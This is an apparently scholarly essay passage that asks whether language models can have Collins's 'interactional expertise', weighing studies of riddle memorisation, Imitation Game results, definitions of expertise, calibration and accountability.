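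Fascendini and colleagues then checked which riddles the models had memorised by giving them the first 40% of each original and asking for the rest. The more thoroughly a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is what we would expect if overshadowing caused the mistakes. A lack of social experience seems unlikely to make models worse at altered versions of the riddles they knew best.

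The comparison with people is less convincing because the models had often memorized a riddle that was new to the people. Hardly any of the people had seen the riddles before, and the researchers dropped the eight answers from those who had. Someone who had told the cowboy joke many times might also say "the horse" before noticing the word "Monday".

The models also answered without the extended reasoning that many of them are capable of, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The experiment therefore tested a model's first reaction more than its ability to reason. Still, reasoning does not seem to have fixed the problem completely. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found a similar drop in performance on simplified versions of well-known mathematical and logical puzzles, mostly because the models had memorised text from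 the web, and reported that the newest reasoning models of the time had the problem too. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 variations of them. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the variations.

Models from 2026 still make these mistakes, but to very different degrees. All nine models that Fascendini and colleagues tested did worse on the altered riddles, including GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest and scored 91% overall. Greater social immersion presumably doesn't explain Gemini's smaller drop. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the post-apocalypse puzzle with 2026 models, and a success would now be hard to interpret because the puzzle and its solution are in print.

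Some of the wrong answers may also come from reading a prompt charitably. A user who asks about a dead cat in a box has quite possibly misstated the original puzzle, and a helpful teacher might answer the question the student meant to ask. But GPT-4o didn't mention the mistake, as a teacher would.

Overshadowing could also mislead specialists who test a model on their own field. A physicist who changes one detail in a standard problem and gets the textbook answer back might attribute the mistake to the model's lack of laboratory experience. Some models may have made the same kind of mistake on the neutron star prompt, because it reads like the many announcements of discoveries in their training data.

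### What would a mistake caused by missing immersion look like?

The best evidence for Collins would be a mistake that well-read outsiders make but people immersed in the field avoid, and that a model keeps making even when it has plenty of time to think and access to every relevant publication.

The mistakes about the goat and the dead cat don't point to missing immersion, because people with no special background avoid both. The suggestion that physicists could turn a large interferometer to face a gravitational wave may do so, but nobody tested whether well-read outsiders would make the same mistake when given that prompt. The most promising candidate is taking respectable-looking work seriously after specialists have quietly stopped believing it, as with Weber's late papers.

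Even then, researchers would have to separate what specialists say from the experience of being among them. They could write down the specialists' private opinions and give them to the model. If the model then judged the papers correctly, it had lacked information that people usually get through immersion but that a document can supply. If it still misjudged similar papers after reading everything the specialists had said, that would be a good reason to think that taking part in the conversation teaches something more.

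### Do models improve only because people write more?

Collins and Thorne theorize that models fail at a new kind of question because nobody has written about it yet. They think later models succeed because people have explained the failure online and the models have trained on these explanations, or because developers have corrected the answer by hand. On this view, a model can seem to be getting cleverer when the real change is in what people have written.

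Collins and Thorne's main example is another version of the Monty Hall puzzle. In 2023, Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass. It still advised the contestant to switch, although anybody could have seen where the car was. About a year later, models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne presume that people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online and that the models had picked up the solution from there. This is plausible, but they give no evidence for it.

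Collins then tried his own version, in which the doors were opaque again and the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, presumably leaving a trail that revealed the right answer. ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne take this as a sign that the model's new understanding was robust, but admit that how it managed this "remains a puzzle".

The version with goat droppings is difficult for their theory to explain, because very probably nobody had published it before Collins thought of it. If the model had only picked up the answer to Fraser's puzzle, it should have failed. It succeeded, so it must have learned something more general, perhaps that clues to the car's position matter more than the usual odds. It may have learned this from human text, but it still had to apply it to a case whose answer wasn't written down.

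Collins and Thorne state their theory in a cautious form and a bold one. In the cautious form, they accept that better designs and training methods also improve models, but argue that one class of apparent improvements depends mainly on people having settled the answers in writing. This could easily be true of a puzzle that went viral. In the bold form, near the end of their paper, they claim that models seem to get cleverer "only because humans are getting cleverer", and that they fail as soon as somebody asks a new kind of question.

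Reinforcement learning is a problem for the bold form. When a model practises on tasks that a program can check, its successful attempts can give it methods that nobody wrote down. Collins accepts this for chess, where he says a neural network can learn to beat anyone in a day or two by playing millions of games against itself. This training uses no human writing about chess. A language model, unlike that network, starts from human text, but its later gains from practice need not come from new text.

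The altered riddles also count against the bold form, the claim that models fail whenever nobody has written out the answer. Fascendini and colleagues made these riddles for the experiment, so the answers were presumably not online, yet the models got about half right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% overall, and half of its questions were altered riddles, so it must have got at least about 82% of those right. The altered riddles are easy, though, so this isn't evidence that models can solve hard new problems.

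The results on the original riddles give Collins and Thorne more support. Models that could recite more of the riddles also solved more, so some of their apparent skill is probably memory. A future model might do better on the altered versions for the same reason, now that the researchers have put their materials online.

### Fields with fixed rules

Collins and Thorne accept that machines can win at chess and also contribute to "hypernormal" sciences such as molecular biology, where specialists agree almost completely about assumptions and procedures. Researchers in these fields learn a uniform way of working by the end of their doctorates. They then make progress by solving many set puzzles, which depends more on time and money than on creativity or persuading colleagues.

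This rests on a distinction between two kinds of action. A soldier can salute by making the same movement every time. A greeting is different, because the words that please one person may sound like a joke or an insult to another. Collins thinks machines can take over work of the first kind, and that most science near the research front is closer to the second.

Chess and checking mathematical proofs fit this account well. But Collins and Thorne also write that any domain in which computers add new knowledge "must be close to being" hypernormal. If a machine's success is the only sign that a field is hypernormal, no success could count against their account. They need a way to classify fields before machines succeed in them.

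Researchers could test whether a field is hypernormal by asking pairs of specialists, separately, whether a series of new results used a sound method and whether the conclusions follow. If the specialists agreed 95% of the time in one field and 60% in another, the first would be a fair candidate for hypernormal status and the second would not. Mathematics might get two different scores, since mathematicians usually come to agree about whether a proof is valid but can disagree for years about whether a theorem is interesting. A valid proof from a machine would then be weak evidence against Collins and Thorne, much weaker than a new definition or problem from a machine that mathematicians chose to build a subject around.

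Collins and Thorne take a definite position on one area, sciences such as the study of Covid lockdowns. They find it very hard to see how computers could contribute there, because the judgements depend on moral codes and on how people will behave. It would be a serious problem for their position if a model contributed something to the argument that specialists with opposing views thought they had to answer, without knowing that it came from a model. A faster way of running the calculations wouldn't count, because it would only confirm that machines are good at calculating.

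Their theory of improvement would need a different test. A developer could take a single pretrained model, give some copies much more reinforcement learning than others, and try them all on unpublished altered puzzles. Every copy would have trained on the same human text, so if the copies with more practice did better, the improvement could not have come from people writing more, unless the developer had included the solutions in the practice tasks.

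Collins would probably welcome a result like that. He thinks outside critics should act as a "red team" and predict that AI will never do something without a particular change, because everyone learns something when the prediction fails. His example is Dreyfus, who argued that no computer would beat a grandmaster because grandmasters see the board as a whole. Computers won anyway, by searching a little further ahead than people had thought necessary. Dreyfus was still right that they didn't play like grandmasters.

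## Does fluency without immersion count as interactional expertise?

A chess computer that beats grandmasters is good at chess, whether or not it chooses its moves as they do. A language model that could talk about gravitational waves as well as Collins would less obviously have interactional expertise, because Collins and his critics have defined that expertise in different ways.

Suppose that a physicist emails eight questions about gravitational waves to a language model and to a sociologist who has spent ten years among physicists. The physicist marks both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them, and gives each set 28 points out of 32. Whether the model has interactional expertise then depends on the definition:

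| Definition | What it requires | The sociologist | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By performance | Specialists can't tell the speaker from a member of their field | Has it, as far as eight questions can show | Has it, as far as eight questions can show |
| By origin | The speaker learned the field's language by taking part in its members' conversation | Has it | Lacks it, however good the answers |
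| By use | The speaker can do what interactional experts do, such as refereeing papers, managing a project or carrying questions between fields | Unknown until somebody tries | Unknown until somebody tries |

Collins and Evans have used all of these definitions at different times. In 2002 they described interactional expertise by its use, as enough knowledge to talk interestingly with scientists and carry out a sociological study of them. Collins's 2004 definition added that the expertise comes from socialization among practitioners. The strong interactional hypothesis is that talk alone can make someone as fluent as a practitioner, and its only standard for comparing speakers is their performance.

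### Judging by use

Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, want to return to the 2002 definition. They think interactional experts are valuable for the perspectives they bring, not for sounding like other experts, and they worry that making the Imitation Game the standard would exclude people whose knowledge science needs. The University of Waterloo's page about this research, *Interactional Expertise*, goes further and describes failing to sound like a traditional expert as a possible asset. French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, similarly argues that computers should interact with people instead of imitating them. A language model that doesn't write like a physicist might still find the flaw in a physicist's argument.

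Collins was useful to the physicists. Dan Davies writes in his essay *faking versus making* that they often sought him out for gossip and news of what other laboratories were doing. A model that has read only published work couldn't do this, because it wouldn't have the news. The models in Thelwall's study wouldn't make good referees either, since they reported clear errors in most of the articles he showed them, but other models might. So a model could count as an interactional expert for one purpose and not another.

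That is helpful to someone who needs a referee, but it is a poor definition. These jobs require more than fluency. A project manager needs authority over a budget, for example, and a referee may need to check a calculation. And a search engine can carry a question from one field to another, though no one thinks it has mastered either field's language.

Judging by use also blurs the line between interactional and contributory expertise. Davies asks how Collins's understanding differs from that of a laboratory head who makes the decisions but hasn't run an experiment for ten years. He also thinks that someone with only interactional expertise could obviously co-author a literature review, and quite possibly help with original research. *On interactional expertise*, a philosophical critique of Collins, objects that his category already puts activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some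 science administrators on the same level. The uses of interactional expertise explain why it matters, but they don't define it, and a definition based on them would let in even more people.

### A dilemma about the Imitation Game

Interactional expertise could be defined by performance or by how it was acquired, and both definitions create a difficulty for anyone who thinks it requires immersion. If passing the Imitation Game is the criterion, a model that passes has the expertise, however it learned. If immersion is part of the definition, the game can't establish that anyone has the expertise, including Collins. The physicists who marked his answers saw only what he wrote, and they would have given the same marks to the same answers from someone who had learned only by reading.

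Collins and Evans define interactional expertise by how it is acquired, and write that the definition must involve acquiring language and tacit knowledge "through interaction with the expert community". They deny that they ever made passing the imitation game a criterion, partly because most of their games compare groups and can't certify individuals. But they also say that Collins showed he had interactional expertise by passing the game, to the extent that the test was reasonable.

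These statements are compatible. The game showed that Collins was fluent, and his travel records could show that he had been immersed. A definition can coherently include a cause. For example, a burn from a lamp may look exactly like sunburn, even to a doctor who examines it, but it isn't sunburn because the sun didn't cause it.

But such a definition makes the dispute about models much less interesting. "Models lack interactional expertise" would then be true by definition, like "lamps don't cause sunburn", and it wouldn't help a physicist decide whether to trust a model's answer. We would also have no name for whatever the model and the sociologist have in common.

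Collins has sometimes written as if the ability mattered more than how someone acquired it. When he invited readers to work out his reply to Barish before reading on, he told them that if they could, his long stay with the physicists might not have been necessary. He didn't say that they would still lack interactional expertise because they had never met a physicist.

Collins and Evans want immersion in the definition for a practical reason: to stop people who wrongly believe they understand a science from claiming a say in technical decisions. They suggest asking about time spent with specialists, which is easy to check, whereas outsiders are bad at judging fluency. This is a good reason to treat immersion as evidence of expertise, as employers do with a degree, but not to say that nobody could have the expertise without it. They also suggest asking whether the person knows, without a formal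 explanation, which of the field's publications are credible, and that is a test of performance.

### Replacing a person unnoticed

Collins has been even more willing to judge machines by performance. In a 1990 book he called a Turing-type test good because it measures how far a machine can be "located in an interactional network without strain". He added that we judge people the same way.

Collins made the same point in 2024, when he described what he sees as the aim of AI: building a "social prosthesis", an entity that can take a person's place in society without anyone noticing. He called the Turing Test a good test of this, at least for fluency in language. He also wrote that a social prosthesis would have to be capable of socialization. If this is part of the definition, passing the test can't show that a machine is a social prosthesis. If it is a prediction about what a machine would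 need in order to pass, a machine that passed without being socialized would prove it wrong.

The Finnish Turing test by Segersven and Henttonen is some evidence against the prediction, because ChatGPT passed it in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. In earlier games, judges caught human pretenders most easily by their clumsy use of the local style, a mistake ChatGPT avoided. Even so, chatting for an hour or so is much less demanding than taking a person's place in society, and the judges were not testing specialist knowledge.

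A machine can also replace someone unnoticed because nobody is checking. Seberger, Datta Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Communicative surrogates and the ethics of LLM-mediated communication*, point out that chatbots now do some of the drafting, advising and explaining that people used to do for one another, without clearly signalling when they stop helping a person and start replacing one. Collins considers this dangerous as long as the machines can make an occasional devastating mistake. He compares it with the British Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices after faulty accounting software showed money missing. The software had taken over a bookkeeper's work, but that didn't show it could do the work well. So "unnoticed" has to mean that competent judges looked for a difference and couldn't find one.

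Judges also have to look for differences in technical substance rather than style. As the computer scientist Stuart Shieber notes, a machine's answers can be sensible but still give it away by being stilted. A physicist who identifies the model by its prose has not thereby found anything wrong with its physics. Collins and Evans make a similar allowance for people, saying that those who claim interactional expertise should ask whether they could pass an ideal game in which the judges considered only the technical substance and all other signs of the player's background had been removed.

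### What eight questions can miss

The best objection to defining interactional expertise by performance is that a short test samples very little of an open-ended ability. Specialists can talk about anything that comes up in their field, and answering eight questions doesn't show that the model in our example can do the same.

Suppose that on one question in 20, the model gives an answer no specialist would give. If its mistakes are independent, it has a 0.95⁸, or about 66%, chance of answering eight questions without making one. The physicist would need to ask 59 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such mistake. If the model makes a mistake on only one question in 100, the physicist would need to ask 299.

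The same calculation applies to Collins, but we know more about people. When a person who has spent ten years in a field gives eight good answers, we can fairly expect a good ninth, because we have met many people and know roughly how their knowledge fits together. Eight good answers from a model are weaker evidence, because a model can solve a hard puzzle and then fail an easier version of it. Immersion therefore affects how much a short test can prove, even though it isn't part of the expertise.

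*The flawed Turing test*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that passing a Turing test means less if a machine was built to pass it than if it was built for an unrelated job and passed unexpectedly. The essay calls this a matter of degree and accepts that longer and more complicated tests would be harder to pass by design. Developers don't usually build models to pass as physicists, but they do train them to give answers that experts rate highly, which is close to what the physicist in our example measured.

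These are reasons for a longer test, but they don't suggest a difference in kind. A model can answer 299 questions in an afternoon, though finding specialists to mark the answers would be harder. *The Turing Test*, a draft paper, describes the extreme case of a pen pal who emails people for a lifetime without giving them reason to doubt that he is a person. The paper argues that if they then learned he was a machine, it would be arbitrary to decide that he had never understood any of the conversation. One can doubt this conclusion about minds and still agree that a lifetime of good conversation about gravitational waves would show mastery of the field's language.

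Davies asks whether a machine that has consumed a huge body of literature could handle situations entirely outside it. He is asking about contributory expertise, but new situations also arise in conversation. A fair test would therefore need to include follow-up questions and questions about events after the model's training ended.

### Keeping up with the field

A year after the first test, the physicist sends the sociologist and the model the same eight questions. Specialists have since changed their minds about two of them. The sociologist has been to the conferences and gives the new answers, but the model gives the old ones unless someone has updated it or connected it to the internet.

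Collins found, when he went to fewer meetings, that command of a field's language fades without continual contact. On this view, interactional expertise has to be maintained, like physical fitness, and a snapshot of a model's abilities misses this essential feature.

Researchers could measure how well a speaker keeps up with a field by comparing when most specialists changed their answer to a question with when the speaker did. Collins's outdated answer about underground detectors would count against him. A model that could look up new papers might be only weeks behind what specialists had published, but further behind on opinions they had shared only in conversation.

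Collins and Thorne write that models cannot, or do not currently, access what experts say to one another. If models cannot access this talk, there is a difference in kind, but if they only lack access at present, a research group could close the gap by letting a model listen to its conversations. Collins and Thorne report nothing about the physicists' conversation that shows a machine could not follow it.

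The need to keep up is also a problem for the definition by origin. Collins will always have spent those years among the physicists, but the expertise he gained fades when he stays away. Collins and Evans say that even scientists who once did the relevant work should sometimes have no say because their expertise is out of date, and they cite two whose views influenced Thabo Mbeki's policy on HIV drugs. Past immersion is therefore not enough, and everyone must also continue to perform as an expert would.

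### Knowing where one's knowledge ends

In the same 2024 article, Collins admits that he isn't up to date with the technical side of AI. He had passed two Imitation Games as a gravitational-wave physicist, but he says he "wouldn't have a hope" in one about the AI content of his own article. People want experts to recognize the limits of their knowledge in this way. A physicist who consults a sociologist like Collins needs to know which answers to rely on, and the sociologist can say "I'd ask someone who works on mirrors about that."

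The sociologist and the model may each have given one bad answer, but the sociologist may have labelled it a guess, which the marks out of 32 don't reflect. Leaving out that warning would probably count as a failure of reflexivity in the classification from *More problems of large language models*.

A tester can check this too, by asking how confident the speaker is in each answer. Suppose two speakers each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first says "90% sure" for 50 answers and gets 45 of them right, then says "50% sure" for the other 50 and gets 25 right. The second says "90% sure" every time. They know the same amount about the field, but a listener can use only the first speaker's confidence to decide which answers to check.

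Sounding unsure is not, by itself, evidence of interactional expertise. In the Finnish test, Segersven and Henttonen asked a model to write the instructions for its own role, which included forgetting details, giving evasive answers and expressing uncertainty now and then. Such hesitation helps a model pass as a person, but it would mislead a physicist if it were unrelated to where the model was likely to be wrong. The tester therefore has to check whether the model expresses doubt about the things it gets wrong.

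People are not always good at this either. Collins, for example, felt sure of his answer about underground detectors. One could argue that a real expert must reflect on what they know, and that a model with well-placed doubts only imitates reflection. That would be a difference in kind, but it would concern self-awareness, which is not part of the definition of interactional expertise.

### Answering for what one says

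Suppose the physicist acts on a wrong answer and wastes six months. The sociologist would be embarrassed, and colleagues would be slower to trust him or her next time. A model has no standing among physicists to lose, although they could stop using it and complain to its developer.

DuVall (2026) argues in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, a master's thesis in philosophy, that a model can, in limited circumstances, be a credible expert but not a credible testifier in the standard sense. If a model is fluent without immersion, this distinction suggests that a reader might have good grounds for relying on its output, as with a well-tested instrument, without being able to take its word for anything.

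Accountability is the most convincing difference in kind between a model and a member of a research community, and more training would not remove it. Laws or contracts could make a developer pay for a model's mistakes, but the developer would then be accountable rather than the model.

However, responsibility for one's judgements separates Collins from the physicists too. Collins wrote that Barish had to take responsibility for his judgement about the noise. Collins could be wrong about LIGO without having to explain himself to its funders. If interactional expertise required that kind of responsibility, Collins, who coined the term, would not qualify.

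Responsibility matters more when an interactional expert takes on a job. Collins once imagined a case in which gravitational waves, combined with living near a power line, caused cancer, and he suspected that people like him might then deserve more weight than they do in pure physics. Collins and Evans later suggested that such people might draw attention to uncertainties the physicists had learned to overlook. A committee that took such advice would want to know who was responsible for it. A referee is similarly accountable, because the editor knows the referee's name even if the author may not. So a model could be fluent enough for these jobs and still be the wrong choice.

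### Expertise as a relation between people

Some researchers would object that this discussion treats expertise as something an individual speaker possesses. "Relational Expertise: What Machines Can't Know", an article in the Journal of Management Studies (summarised in emlyon's *What AI Can't Know*), argues that experts produce, apply and gain recognition for their expertise through relations with others. For example, lawyers rely on knowing how to navigate the courts as well as on knowing the law. Weather scientists present their forecasts to suit their clients' needs, and puppeteers perform differently for the stage and for the screen. Patients trust a doctor partly because the doctor has a licence.

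The paper concludes that this kind of expertise is hard for developers to observe and will not appear in training data. It also predicts that someone with relational expertise will have to translate a model's advice before clients can use it, and that society will still hold professionals responsible for it.

The view explains something that a list of correct answers leaves out. Collins, for example, needed to know who made an argument to judge how seriously to take it. But the claim about training data is too strong, because published reviews and replies record some of these relations. The view also concerns professions with clients and licences, and interactional expertise requires neither.

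Treating expertise as a relation doesn't rule out models, because a model could enter into the relevant relations. If physicists began bringing their arguments to a model before meetings and changed their plans because of its objections, the model would have a place in their network, which is what Collins required of a machine in 1990. Specialists would have to be the ones who recognized it as an expert, though.

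Segersven and Henttonen also treat passing a test as a relation between the judge and the pretender. The judge identifies the pretender when the judge's ability to tell members from outsiders exceeds the pretender's fluency. A model can therefore pass with one group and fail with another, or fail with the same group once its members know more about AI. Test results need careful interpretation for this reason, but their dependence on the judge doesn't make the model's fluency an illusion, just as needing an opponent to show skill at chess doesn't make that skill an illusion.

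In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock*, a study of a model among rock climbers, Segersven and Arminen (2025) credit the model's language skills to "human-AI ensembles". Much of the model's skill comes from the people who wrote the training text and rated the answers. This is true, but Collins says much the same about people. In his account, the brain mostly extracts knowledge from the groups around it, so his own fluency in physics came largely from physicists.

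### What to call it

Few philosophers have said explicitly whether language models can have interactional expertise. Budding accepts that they have tacit knowledge, but in a sense that doesn't depend on belonging to a group. Far more has been written on the parallel question of whether models are intelligent. In *Has AI Succeeded*, Rapaport (2026) distinguishes three positions: models have passed the Turing Test and so show signs of intelligence, they have passed but still aren't intelligent, or they haven't passed. Disputes about interactional expertise divide in the same way, and people can easily mistake a disagreement about its definition for one about what models can do.

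The definition by performance is the most useful one for language models, provided the performance is long, includes new questions, stays up to date and satisfies specialists who are looking for mistakes. We already treat ordinary languages this way. Someone who learned French from books and films speaks French if French people can talk with them about anything without noticing a gap. Their friends may be surprised that anyone could learn French this way, and want to listen for longer before believing it, but they wouldn't say the person was speaking some other language.
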